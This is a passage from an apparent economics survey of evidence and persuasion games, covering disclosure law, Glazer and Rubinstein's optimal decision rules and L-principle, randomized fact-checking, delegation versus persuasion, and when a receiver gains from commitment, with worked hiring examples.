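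This shows that the receiver can deter withholding without assuming low quality. The receiver's suspicion only has to make withholding unattractive to every sender who might try it. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, apply the same approach to a wide class of games, in which the players attribute any unexpected message to one particular type of sender. Mathis, in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, extends Seidmann and Winter's conditions to senders who can prove only some of what they know.

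### Whether the law should require disclosure

Grossman concluded from unravelling that sellers will disclose even if no law requires it, provided that disclosure is free and lying is already illegal. He thought that a law requiring disclosure could even do harm. American securities law requires a company that issues shares to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. When the shares do badly, buyers can sue over something the company left out and search its records for evidence. Companies protect themselves by disclosing far too much, which makes it hard for buyers to find what matters.

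These premises often fail. Grossman himself noted that buyers may not know what to ask. A house can have too many possible defects for a seller to sensibly certify that each one is absent, and a buyer cannot be suspicious of silence about a problem she has never heard of. A law requiring the seller to report the defects he knows about is much cheaper to follow. A duty to disclose would also help naive buyers and honest sellers with no proof, who get 0.414 for items worth 0.5 because other sellers hide their evidence.

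There is a good argument against mandatory disclosure when sellers withhold evidence because proof costs money. In the example with a cost of 0.1, a law would make the remaining fifth of sellers pay for proof too. Average spending would rise from 0.08 to 0.1, and the average price would stay at 0.5. Sellers already spend more on disclosure than is good for them as a group. The argument is weaker if other people can use the information, as when a competitor learns how strong demand is. Smith accepts that society may then gain from disclosure that costs the firm money. A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce if nobody can tell who has evidence. Searching company records would reveal this, but Grossman blamed such searches for excessive disclosure.

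The buyer facing a fixed price of 3.50 is a harder case for Grossman's conclusion. Proof is free, everyone knows that the seller has it, and the buyer reasons correctly, yet she can still buy items of quality 3 that she would refuse if she knew their quality. A law requiring sellers to state the exact quality would prevent those purchases. Grossman's claim is therefore safest for facts, such as the weight of a diamond, that buyers know to ask about, that sellers certainly have and can prove cheaply, and that are reflected in a price free to move. He urged "extreme caution" wherever disclosure or warranties are costly.

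## When the decision-maker commits to a rule first: delegation with evidence

A firm that judges each application as it comes can end up hiring all 60 letter holders if the agency shows only their letters. It then makes the right decision on 75 of the 100 applicants. If the firm instead announces, before the agency puts anyone forward, that it will hire only people with certificates, the agency has an incentive to show all 30 certificates. The firm then makes the right decision on 85 applicants.

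Glazer and Rubinstein study how a receiver should choose such an announcement. Her *decision rule* gives every message a probability of acceptance. The sender knows the rule and the state, and he sends the available message with the highest probability of acceptance, α. The receiver errs with probability 1 − α in an acceptable state and α in a rejectable state. The best rule minimizes her average error probability, weighted by the prior. The sender's payoff does not enter this objective. If some mistakes are worse for her than others, she can weight them more heavily without changing the analysis.

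Hoefer and colleagues call this problem *constrained delegation* because the receiver in effect has the sender inspect the state and look for evidence that meets the receiver's standard. A company does this when it sets candidates a test and promises to hire whoever does well. Whether the receiver would still want to keep her promise after seeing the evidence is a separate question.

### Listing the firm's rules

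Glazer and Rubinstein compare messages to bridges across a river. Each traveller is either welcome or unwelcome on the other side and can use only certain bridges. The decision-maker can open or close a bridge but cannot turn back individual travellers, so she chooses which bridges to open to get the largest surplus of welcome over unwelcome arrivals.

The firm in the hiring example has three bridges, which are the certificate, the letter and silence. It can open or close each, so it has eight rules, but these have only four different results:

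| Messages the firm accepts | Good hired | Bad hired | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Certificate | 25 | 5 | 85 |
| Letter, with or without the certificate | 35 | 25 | 75 |
| Silence, with or without the others | 35 | 65 | 35 |

If the firm accepts the letter, refusing the certificate makes no difference, because every certificate holder also has a letter that the agency can show instead. The firm therefore cannot hire only the 30 applicants who have a letter but no certificate, though it would not want to, since it would be right about just 55 applicants. Accepting silence means hiring everyone. Hoefer and colleagues point out that the same holds for any global signal, so a receiver who does not want to accept everyone has to refuse such a signal.

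The firm's best rule is to hire every applicant who has a certificate and no one else. The agency then gets 30 people hired, half as many as when the firm does not commit to a rule. The firm still makes 15 mistakes: it hires five bad applicants who have certificates and turns away ten good ones who do not.

### Why the rule needs no randomness

The firm could also randomize, for example by hiring each applicant who comes with a letter with probability 40%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some rule without randomness always does at least as well.

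Suppose the firm hires everyone with a certificate, 40% of those for whom the agency shows a letter, and 10% of those for whom it shows nothing. On average, the firm decides correctly on 77 applicants: 25 of the certificate holders, 16 of the 30 with only a letter, and 36 of the 40 with no papers. The lowest hiring chance strictly between 0 and 1 is 10%, and it is the best the agency can get for the 40 applicants with no papers. All of them are bad, so the firm gains by lowering their chance to zero. Nobody else's chance changes, because the agency was already using a better message for everyone else. The firm now decides correctly on 81 applicants on average.

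The lowest remaining chance, 40%, applies to ten good applicants and 20 bad ones, so the firm again does better to lower it to zero, and then decides correctly on 85 applicants. If the group had held more good applicants than bad, the firm would have raised the chance to the next one in use, 100%. That too would have changed nothing for anyone outside the group. Each step removes one intermediate chance and never adds errors, so after enough steps no randomness is left. With infinitely many states, rules without randomness can come as close to the lowest possible error as the receiver likes.

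The result extends beyond yes-or-no decisions. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher 2011) shows that it holds whenever the receiver's payoff is a concave function of the sender's. Suppose the firm sets a salary, the agency wants it high, and the firm loses the square of the gap between the salary and what the applicant is worth. The agency values a coin toss between 20,000 and 40,000 as much as a certain 30,000, but the coin toss gives the firm a larger expected loss. The firm can therefore replace every such lottery with its average without changing what the agency chooses to show.

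### A lower limit on the errors

Checking every rule is impractical when there are many messages, so Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the *L-principle* to prove that a rule is the best without trying the others. If every message available in an acceptable state is also available in at least one state from a set of rejectable states, then under any rule the error probabilities in the acceptable state and all the states in the set add up to at least 1.

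To prove this, let α be the sender's best chance of acceptance in the acceptable state, so the receiver errs there with probability 1 − α. The message that gives the sender this chance is also available in one of the rejectable states, so the receiver errs in that state with probability at least α. These two error probabilities alone sum to at least 1.

In the hiring example, a good applicant with only a letter and a bad applicant with only a letter have the same messages, so the firm's error probabilities for the two add up to at least 1. Out of every 100 applicants, ten good ones and 20 bad ones have only a letter, and pairing each of these good applicants with a bad one gives at least ten errors. Pairing the five bad certificate holders with five good certificate holders gives at least five more. So no rule, random or not, can make fewer than 15 errors, and accepting only applicants with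 the certificate makes exactly 15.

The L-principle can also lead to the best rule when nobody has guessed it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, with finitely many states, the receiver can proceed in two steps:

1. Give every state an error of 0 or 1, so that each group of states covered by the principle contains at least one error, and do this with the smallest total probability of error.
2. Accept a message if it is available in some acceptable state with error 0 and every rejectable state in which it is available already has error 1.

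The second step always works. Suppose each message available in some acceptable state with error 0 were also available in a rejectable state with error 0. These states together would form a group without any error, which the first step rules out. The first step takes more work, and in large problems it can take impractically long.

### Five facts, two of which the speaker may show

The principle settles the case of the listener who wants to accept if at least three of five facts support the speaker. If he may show three, she makes no mistakes. If he may show only two, she has to decide which pairs persuade her. All 32 combinations of facts are equally likely, so errors can be counted out of 32:

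| Pairs the listener accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two supporting facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbours, such as 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A rule that accepts any two supporting facts lets through all ten types of speaker with exactly two. Requiring neighbouring facts rejects six of those ten, but it also wrongly rejects a speaker whose supporting facts are 1, 3 and 5. The grouping rule avoids that mistake because any three facts include two from the same group. It wrongly accepts only speakers whose supporting facts are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

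The L-principle shows that four errors is the minimum. A speaker with exactly three supporting facts can show any of three pairs, or fewer facts, and for each pair there is a speaker who has only those two facts. The errors in these four states therefore add up to at least 1. There are ten such groups of states, one for each way to have exactly three supporting facts. Adding them up counts every two-fact state three times, so the errors in the three-fact states plus three times the errors in the two-fact states come to at least 10. Some best rule uses no randomness, so its error in each state is either 0 or 1. Three errors would contribute at most 9 to the sum, so there must be at least four. Without the result that randomness is unnecessary, the sum would only show that the minimum is at least 3⅓.

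Facts 1 and 2 persuade the listener and facts 1 and 4 do not, although the first pair is no better evidence in itself. The listener gains by rejecting some pairs, because a speaker with only two supporting facts may have a pair that is rejected, while a speaker with three always has a pair that persuades. Glazer and Rubinstein think such a rule is most natural where the groups are obvious. If the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, supporting opinions from two women or two men would persuade the listener, but those from one woman and one man would not.

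### Two test scores, one of which the speaker may show

A speaker has taken two tests, with scores drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The listener wants to accept if the scores add up to at least 1, but the speaker can show only one of them.

If the listener had chosen at random which score to see, any score above 1/2 would make a sufficient total more likely than not. Suppose she therefore accepts any score of at least 1/2. She never rejects a speaker she should accept, but she wrongly accepts many with one good score and one very bad one, and she errs with probability 1/4. She would do equally well by ignoring the speaker and applying the same cutoff to the first test.

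Raising the threshold *t* makes the listener less likely to accept a speaker wrongly but more likely to reject one wrongly. She wrongly accepts speakers who have one score above *t* and a total below 1, with probability (1 − *t*)². She wrongly rejects speakers whose scores are both below *t* but add up to more than 1, with probability (2*t* − 1)²/2. The total probability of a mistake is smallest at *t* = 2/3, where it is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

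The threshold is higher because a speaker shows his better score. If he shows 0.6, the other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, so it reaches the necessary 0.4 only one time in three. If he shows 2/3, the other score is high enough half the time.

No other rule does better, including rules that don't use a threshold. The listener should accept a speaker with scores of (0.6, 0.6). Lowering one score by 1/3 gives two speakers she should reject, with scores of about (0.27, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.27). Whichever score the first speaker shows, one of these two can show it as well, so the errors on the three speakers add up to at least 1. (The three points form an L when plotted with one score on each axis.) Glazer and Rubinstein use such triples, no two of which overlap, to cover all three regions where the threshold rule makes mistakes. Each region has an area of 1/18, so any rule's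 error is at least 3/18.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) studies this with a laboratory card game. The sender holds two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and the receiver wants to accept if they add up to at least 11. If the receiver saw a card picked at random, a 6 would be enough to accept, because the other card is at least 5 in five cases out of nine. But if the sender chooses which card to show, accepting any 6 or better is wrong for 20 of the 81 possible hands. Requiring at least a 7 is wrong for 15, which is the minimum, and requiring at least an 8 is wrong for 16.

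### Taking a statement at face value

Taking evidence at face value would make the listeners with the scores and the cards too lenient, but in another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples it makes the receiver too strict. A television producer wants a guest with strong views of any kind. A candidate is a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender who can talk like either (0.3), or someone with no views who can only stay silent (0.3).

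When the producer hears a dovish statement, the speaker must be a dove or a pretender. Under the prior, the speaker is a real dove with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%, so the producer says no. The same calculation leads the producer to reject anyone who makes a hawkish statement. The producer then invites nobody and is wrong 40% of the time. Inviting anyone who makes either statement is wrong only for pretenders, or 30% of the time. The calculation fails because it counts every pretender twice, once against the hawks and once against the doves, although a pretender can make only one of the two statements.

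Glazer and Rubinstein connect this to *pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies what people take an utterance to mean beyond its literal content. Listeners need different conventions for a persuader than for a friend, and Glazer and Rubinstein suggest thinking of these conventions as rules that a designer chose to serve the listener. On that view, the receiver's commitment can be a shared understanding of what counts as a good argument, without any formal announcement.

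### When the receiver chooses what to check

In all these cases the sender decides which evidence the receiver sees. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) had earlier given that choice to the receiver in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. The sender makes a claim about everything he knows, and she can then check one fact before she decides. She again commits in advance to how she will respond, but here randomizing can help her.

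Suppose an applicant has had three employers, each equally likely to have been satisfied with him or not, and a firm wants to hire him if at least two were. The firm has time for only one reference. If the applicant supplies it, the firm can do no better than to insist on a reference from one particular employer. It then makes a mistake in two of the eight equally likely cases. It hires him when only that employer was satisfied, and rejects him when only the other two were.

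If the firm makes the hiring decision itself, it can ask the applicant to name two satisfied employers, phone one of them chosen by coin toss, and hire him if the answer is good. An applicant with two or three satisfied employers always gets the job, and one with none never does. An applicant with exactly one has to name a dissatisfied employer as well, so he is hired half the time. Three of the eight cases are of this kind, so the firm makes an average of 1.5 errors across the eight cases, instead of 2 errors. The L-principle holds here too and implies that 1.5 is the minimum.

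The firm has time to check only one of the applicant's two claims, but because it tosses a coin to choose which, he risks being caught if he lies about either. If he knew whom the firm was going to phone, he could safely lie about the other claim, so the firm would learn nothing from it. In the earlier setting the firm could randomise only over whether to accept, which cannot give the applicant a reason to say anything more.

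The gain from randomizing can be large when a single fact is uninformative on its own. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to question only one. Each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten versions of events. The judge can ask the suspect's lawyer what each witness said, then question one chosen by coin toss. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them to win the suspect's release, and the judge finds out half the time. The witnesses agree in ten of the 100 possible cases, so the judge makes five errors on average, compared with nine under the best rule that doesn't randomize.

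A receiver who can check one of two facts can always keep her probability of error to 1/3 or less. Let *d* be the probability that the state is acceptable. Rejecting everybody gives an error of *d*. Choosing which fact to check by coin toss, and accepting if the sender's claim about it is true, gives an error of at most (1 − *d*)/2, since a sender in a rejectable state has to lie about at least one fact. The smaller of *d* and (1 − *d*)/2 is never more than 1/3. A receiver who relies on what the sender shows has no such guarantee, because if acceptable and rejectable states are equally likely and allow the same messages, she is wrong half the time under any rule.

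A result of Noga Alon's implies that a fair coin is always enough in the case with two facts. Sometimes she needs no coin at all. In the two-scores example, she can do no better than 1/6 even if she chooses which score to check, and the threshold of 2/3 still achieves it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this more generally for two scores when all combinations are equally likely, a higher score is always a better sign, and the set of combinations she should reject is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. In Burdea and colleagues' card game, too, the receiver's best possible payoff is the same whoever picks the card.

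Rules that are equally good for the decision-maker can differ a good deal for the sender. In one of the 2004 examples, both facts are numbers from 1 to 5, and the state is acceptable if they add up to 6, 8 or 10. Asking to see a 5 and checking by coin toss both produce eight errors in 25 cases, but the sender wins acceptance in nine cases under the first rule and in an average of 17 under the second.

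Checking also makes cheap talk useful when nobody commits to anything. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a seller knows which of a product's features are good, and a buyer can inspect one of them before deciding whether to pay a fixed price. In one kind of equilibrium, the seller names the best few features, and the buyer inspects one of those at random and buys only if it is good. The seller gains because the buyer inspects a better feature than she would have found by chance. Naming more features makes a sale less likely, but it can sustain the equilibrium at a higher price.

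In *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) study a receiver who wants to learn everything and a sender whose payoff depends on the receiver's beliefs. They find that randomly checking a single fact is enough for the receiver to learn everything in many cases, but not all. Ball and Gao note that a seller who only wants a yes does not meet the necessary condition for this.

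### Letting the informed side choose the action

Economists more often use "delegation" for a different problem, without evidence, which Holmström posed in 1977 and 1984. The receiver lets the sender choose the action, but only from a set that she permits. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) describes the same problem with a rule that fixes an action for every report the sender might make. The two descriptions are equivalent because a sender who knows which action follows each report can choose among those actions by choosing what to report.

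In the example where the agency wants every grade to be 0.1 higher than the applicant's ability, the firm lost about 0.031 on average when the agency could only talk. If the firm lets the agency set the grades, each one is 0.1 too high and the loss falls to 0.01. Allowing any grade up to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.0087, and no other cap does better. Applicants with ability below 0.8 still get 0.1 too much, but those above 0.8 all get 0.9, which is closer to the right grade on average.

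The cap works because the agency wants different grades for different applicants. If the firm could only hire or reject people, a cap would be useless because the agency would choose "hire" for everyone whenever the firm allowed it. With evidence, the firm can sort applicants by whether they can meet its standard, even if the agency wants the same decision for all of them.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, connect Holmström's problem with persuasion. In both problems one party, the *principal*, sets the terms, and another, the *agent*, chooses an action. In delegation, the agent knows the state and the principal limits the actions. In persuasion, the agent may take any action and the principal limits what he learns about the state. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk mostly consider *monotone* persuasion, in which the agent learns which interval the state lies in,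 as with school grades. (Some intervals may be single points, so that he learns the state exactly.)

A set of numbers between 0 and 1 can describe the permitted actions in a delegation problem or the boundaries between intervals in a persuasion problem. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that every delegation problem of this type has a matching persuasion problem, and vice versa, in which each set gives the principal the same payoff up to a change of scale. The best set for one problem is therefore the best for the other.

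The matching problem has different payoffs from the original. Suppose the agent wants the action to equal the state, and all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 1/6 when it is below and 2/3 when it is above. If he knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he chooses 1/6 for states below their midpoint, 5/12, and 2/3 for states above it. So for states between 1/3 and 5/12, he chooses 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

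To match the problems properly, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk swap the roles of states and actions. Their proof goes through a third problem, which the following example illustrates. A buyer is considering a used machine whose reliability *s* lies between 0 and 1. She gains *s* − *t* by buying it, where *t* is her own standard, also between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. She cannot see *s*, but a dealer offers her a choice of three tests, each showing whether *s* reaches a cutoff of 0, 0.5 or 1.

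The buyer does best to pick the cutoff closest to her standard and buy if the machine passes. A buyer with a standard of 0.3 picks 0.5, and one with a standard of 0.2 picks 0, which every machine passes. This is a delegation problem, in which the buyer knows the state *t* and chooses an action from a permitted list.

Now suppose the dealer drops the tests and tells every buyer whether the reliability is above or below 0.5. The machine's expected reliability is then 0.75 or 0.25. The buyer with a standard of 0.3 buys only after the good report, and the buyer with a standard of 0.2 buys after either, as before. This is a persuasion problem in which the unknown state is *s* and the response to each report is a dividing line between the standards of those who buy and those who don't. The standards, which were the states in the delegation problem, are now the scale on which the response is measured,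 and the cutoffs, which were the permitted actions, are now the boundaries between reports.

The equivalence between persuasion and delegation lets economists solve a problem in whichever form is easier. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply it to a regulator who can limit a monopolist's prices but does not know the monopolist's costs. In the persuasion version, with linear demand and costs that cluster around a single peak, the best policy reveals low states exactly and lumps all the high ones together. In the delegation version, this corresponds to allowing any price up to a cap. The cap should be higher if the monopolist is free to shut down, because a shutdown destroys all the gains from trade, while a price that is too high destroys only some of them. The published version (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) extends the equivalence to rules that involve chance.

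## When the decision-maker's rule needs no enforcing

A receiver who announces a rule in advance often wants to break it later. For example, when the firm lets the agency set any grade up to 0.9, the agency gives an applicant of ability 0.3 a grade of 0.4, because it wants every grade to be 0.1 higher than the ability. The firm can then work out the ability from the grade and would like to lower the grade to 0.3. An agency that expected this would ask for a higher grade from the start, and it could again tell the firm only whether ability is "low" or "high". The firm's average loss would rise from about 0.0087 to 0.031, so the firm needs a binding commitment, such as a contract.

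The promise to hire only applicants with certificates is different. Once the agency has shown its 30 certificates, 25 of the holders are good, so the firm wants to hire them all. Of the 30 applicants who have only a letter, 20 are bad, and so are all 40 with no papers, so the firm wants to reject everyone else. It would do the same if it had promised nothing. Glazer and Rubinstein call such a rule *credible*, meaning that the receiver follows it in some equilibrium of the game without commitment. (They use *sequential equilibrium*, which also requires her beliefs after an unexpected message to be ones that small mistakes by the sender could produce.)

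Even a rule that looks arbitrary can be credible. In the example with five facts, the best rule accepts two facts from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and rejects a mixed pair such as 1 and 4. The listener has no reason to accept a mixed pair, because any speaker with three supporting facts has a pair that persuades her and would have shown it. A speaker who shows a mixed pair must therefore have only two. She also has no reason to reject a pair the rule accepts. If she sees facts 1 and 2, the speaker may have only those two, but at least two types with three facts, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}, would also show that pair because they have no other that works.

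### How the pretender splits

The television producer's rule of inviting anyone who makes a statement is less secure. Hawks and doves each make up 20% of the candidates, and the pretenders, who can talk like either, make up 30%.

Suppose the producer has promised to follow this rule and then hears a dovish statement. If every pretender talks like a dove, the speaker is a real dove with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and the producer would rather break the promise. If half the pretenders talk like doves and half like hawks, the probability is 0.2/0.35, or 4/7, and the producer is happy to keep the promise. The pretender gets invited either way, so he has no reason to prefer or avoid an even split.

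The producer wants to keep the promise as long as pretenders choose each statement between one third and two thirds of the time, which is less strict than the even split that Glazer and Rubinstein describe as a knife-edge condition. This range narrows as pretenders become more common. If they made up 40% of candidates, with hawks and doves still at 20% each, the producer would want to keep the promise only if pretenders split exactly evenly. Inviting everyone who speaks would then be wrong 40% of the time, the same as inviting nobody, so the rule stops being credible at the same point where it stops being the best.

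### Why the best yes-or-no rule is always credible

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that if there are finitely many states and the receiver can only accept or reject, every best rule is credible. Their proof uses the bridges again, with welcome and unwelcome travellers who each choose the bridge most likely to be open to them. If several bridges are equally good, a traveller may take any of them. The policy is credible if the travellers can break these ties so that no open bridge carries more unwelcome than welcome travellers, and no closed bridge attracts more welcome than unwelcome travellers.

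Start with the best policy, and choose the way of breaking ties that makes the total imbalance as small as possible. (The imbalance is the surplus of unwelcome travellers on open bridges plus the surplus of welcome travellers at closed ones.) Suppose that some open bridge still carries a surplus of unwelcome travellers. There are two possibilities:

- Some of these travellers could switch to an equally open bridge that has a surplus of welcome ones, either directly or through a chain of moves across balanced bridges. Moving a few of them would reduce the imbalance, which was supposed to be as small as possible already.
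- They have no such alternative. The decision-maker could then close this bridge, together with any balanced bridges they could switch to. This would turn back more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones, so the policy was not the best.

Both lead to a contradiction, and a similar argument works for closed bridges. The producer's problem illustrates the two cases. If all 30 pretenders are on the dove bridge with 20 doves, moving between 10 and 20 of them to the hawk bridge fixes the imbalance. If pretenders could talk only like doves, they could not be moved, and the best policy would be to close the dove bridge.

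The fact-checking rules that Glazer and Rubinstein studied in 2004 are also credible. For example, a firm that tosses a coin to decide which of two named employers to phone doesn't care which one it phones, so it has no reason to ignore the result. If the employer gives a good answer, the firm also wants to hire the applicant.

### What a third action changes

Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle that would explain their result, but they showed that it fails when the receiver has three actions. Their example uses abstract labels but can be restated as a hiring problem. Every applicant prefers a senior post to a junior post and a junior post to none, and the agency shares this ranking. Of 100 applicants, 40 suit the senior post and have no documents. The other 60 suit the junior post, and each has a recent diploma that proves it, but the agency can withhold the diploma. The firm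 gains 1 for each applicant it puts in the right post, loses 1 for each it puts in the wrong post, and gets 0 for each it turns away.

The best rule without randomization gives a junior post to everyone with a diploma and nothing to the rest. The agency shows all 60 diplomas, since a junior post is better than none, and the firm scores 60. But the firm then knows that the remaining 40 suit the senior post, and it could gain another 40 by breaking its promise and hiring them for it. If the agency expects that, it withholds the diplomas to get senior posts for everyone. The firm can then do no better than give all 100 a junior post, which is right for 60 and wrong for 40. Its score is 20 in every equilibrium without commitment.

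Sher found that, when the sender values each outcome the same in every state, the critical assumption is that the receiver's payoff is a concave function of the sender's. This means that if the sender ranks one outcome between two others, the receiver must like it at least as much as a gamble between those two that the sender values the same as that outcome. With only two outcomes, nothing lies in between, so the condition holds automatically. It fails in the example with posts because, for an applicant who suits the senior post, the agency ranks the junior post between the other two outcomes, but the firm ranks it last.

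Without concavity, the firm can also gain by randomizing. Suppose a senior post is worth twice as much to the agency as a junior one. The firm can promise to toss a coin for each applicant without a diploma and give a senior post to those who win. The agency expects the same value whether it shows or withholds a diploma, so it is willing to show it. The firm scores 60 for the diploma holders and an average of 20 for the others, for a total of 80.

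### When the receiver chooses an amount

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) study receivers who choose an amount, such as a salary. In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the dean's loss is the square of the difference between the salary and that worth. The professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The last quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30.

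If the dean makes no promises, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others all say they have none and get 50, the average value of that group. Promising a salary for bad evidence doesn't help the dean. A professor will show a rejection letter only if doing so earns at least as much as showing nothing, so the dean would have to pay professors with rejection letters at least as much as those without evidence, who are worth more. The best salaries that satisfy this are 50 for both groups, which is what they get without any promise.

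Hart and colleagues prove that commitment is worthless to the receiver under four conditions:

1. The sender always wants a higher amount, whatever the state.
2. Whatever the receiver believes, her expected payoff rises up to one best amount and falls after it.
3. Each sender can show everything he has, and if he can pass for another type of sender, he can also show anything that type could show.
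4. Telling the whole truth has a slight advantage over telling part of it.

The condition on payoffs is looser than Sher's concavity, because a sum of strictly concave payoffs always has a single peak, but a sum can have a single peak without the payoffs being concave. The third condition is stricter about the evidence and excludes the diploma form, on which someone with two diplomas can attach only one.

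Commitment regains its value if the sender does not always want more. Suppose half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, if they showed their evidence, the dean would pay them 30 and everyone else 60, so they hide it. Everyone then gets 45, and the dean's average loss is 15², or 225. The dean could instead promise 35 for bad evidence and 65 for none. Both are 15 away from 50, so professors with bad evidence have no reason to hide it, and each salary is only 5 away from the professor's value. The average loss falls to 25. But after seeing the evidence, the dean would like to cut both salaries by 5, and a professor with bad evidence who expects this will hide it.

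The result of Hart and colleagues bears on whether courts should treat a defendant's silence as evidence against him. In the United States, a court may not hold a defendant's refusal to answer questions against him. English law has allowed courts to do so in some cases since 1994. If a court wants its punishments to fit what defendants did, and the four conditions hold, the best policy it could commit to is to interpret silence exactly as a Bayesian judge would. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences. Their argument covers only the accuracy of outcomes, not other reasons for a right to silence, such as protecting suspects from pressure during questioning.

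### A more general test

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms With Evidence*, extend the result to several senders, each with his own evidence. For example, several departments may want the same budget from one manager. For a class of such problems, they show that the receiver does as well without commitment as under the best rule she could commit to, and that she gains nothing from randomizing. She also loses nothing by choosing a rule under which each sender does best by being honest, whatever he expects of the others. They build the equilibrium without commitment from a separate disclosure game between the receiver and each sender.

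Their condition on the senders, *simple type dependence*, requires a sender's payoff from the receiver's actions to be the same function in every state, except that its sign may change. So some senders may want as much as possible and others as little as possible. Hancart (2025) shows in *The (No) Value of Commitment* that commitment can be valuable when this condition fails, even if every sender wants more.

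In hiring terms, suppose the firm gives each applicant a grade of 1, 2 or 3, and 40% of applicants are strong. The other 60% are weak, and each has a paper that proves it, which the agency can withhold. One set of payoffs that fits Hancart's example is:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, strong applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agency, weak applicant | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Firm, strong applicant | 2 | 4 | 5 |
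| Firm, weak applicant | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Without commitment, the firm would give grade 1 to anyone it knew to be weak, so the agency never shows proof of weakness. The firm does best to give everyone grade 2, which yields an average payoff of 1.54. Suppose instead that the firm can promise grade 2 to applicants with proof of weakness and a lottery to everyone else, with a 70% chance of grade 3 and a 30% chance of grade 1. The agency's expected payoff from a weak applicant is 0.7 either way, so it is willing to show the proof. Strong applicants get the lottery, which is worth 4.1 each to the firm, compared with 4 from grade 2, and the firm's average payoff rises to 1.58.

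The agency wants higher grades for everyone, and the firm's payoff is a concave function of the agency's for both kinds of applicant. For a weak applicant, the step from grade 1 to grade 2 matters more to the agency than the step from 2 to 3, while for a strong one both steps matter equally. The agency is therefore more willing to give up a gamble for a safe grade 2 when the applicant is weak, which lets the firm separate the two. The firm must commit to its rule in advance, because once it has seen proof that an applicant is weak, it would rather give grade 1.

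Hancart also gives a sufficient condition for the receiver to gain nothing from commitment, which applies to many kinds of problems besides those with evidence. The condition, called *stable preferred strategies*, concerns small changes to the best rule the receiver could commit to. The sender may reply differently to the changed rule, but after every small enough change, at least one of the sender's best replies must be one that would have earned the receiver her maximum under the original rule.

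The proof uses only rules close to the best one. Under the condition, at least one of these rules gives the receiver her maximum payoff when the sender plays a particular best reply, and no nearby rule would do better for her against that reply. Because her payoff is concave in the rule, no other rule would do better either. She therefore has no reason to depart from the rule, and the sender has no reason to depart from his reply.

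The condition is easier to check when the sender has finitely many strategies. It holds if the receiver's payoff, with the sender's ties broken in her favour, changes continuously as she varies her rule around the best one. The coin toss for senior posts fails this check. If the firm raised the chance of a senior post from 50% to 51%, the agency would withhold all 60 diplomas, and the firm's score would fall from 80 to about −10. When a small change to the receiver's best rule can cause such a drop, she may need commitment to keep to that rule.

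Ben-Porath and colleagues had found a narrower condition in a 2023 draft of *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*. The receiver gains nothing from commitment if, under the best rule, she doesn't care which of the sender's best replies he chooses. Hancart shows that the receiver's payoff is then continuous at that rule. This condition is the principle that Glazer and Rubinstein were missing. In their model, all of a sender's best messages have the same chance of acceptance, and in any given state the receiver's payoff depends only on that chance. The producer invites the pretender whichever statement he makes, so the producer doesn't care which one he chooses.

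### When the sender has to gather the evidence

In all of these examples, the sender already has his evidence. In the published version of the same paper, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) study a sender who has to look for it, such as a company division that tests a prototype before it asks for funding. The receiver's promise can then become complicated. She may have to tell him what to look for, ask what he found, and then choose, perhaps at random, which piece of evidence to see.

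She can skip the last two steps if every collection of evidence he might find contains a fullest report, meaning a piece that only someone with the whole collection could show. She can then always ask for that piece, whatever her goals are. This is normality again, applied to collections instead of states, and the difference can matter. Suppose a sender in state 1 is equally likely to find document A alone or both A and B, and a sender in state 2 always finds B alone. Document A proves that the state is 1, but it isn't a fullest report for a sender with both documents because it doesn't prove that he also has B. For some goals, the receiver has to ask him for B.

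Commitment can regain its value here even if the receiver only accepts or rejects. In Preusser (2022), *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, the sender can pay to improve the odds that his proposal turns out well, and the receiver can verify how it turned out. Without commitment, she typically does no better than she would with no information. This is probably because the sender pays only for enough quality to get a yes, which leaves her barely better off than if she had said no. By committing to a rule, she can get him to pay for more quality. The best rule sometimes rejects proposals she would rather accept and accepts proposals she would rather reject, so she must be able to stick to it in both cases.

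### Good and bad equilibria

A credible rule has an equilibrium that supports it, but the same game may have other equilibria. The hiring example has three possible outcomes when nobody commits:

| What gets an applicant hired | Firm's right decisions | Applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | 85 | 30 |
| A letter | 75 | 60 |
| Nothing | 65 | 0 |

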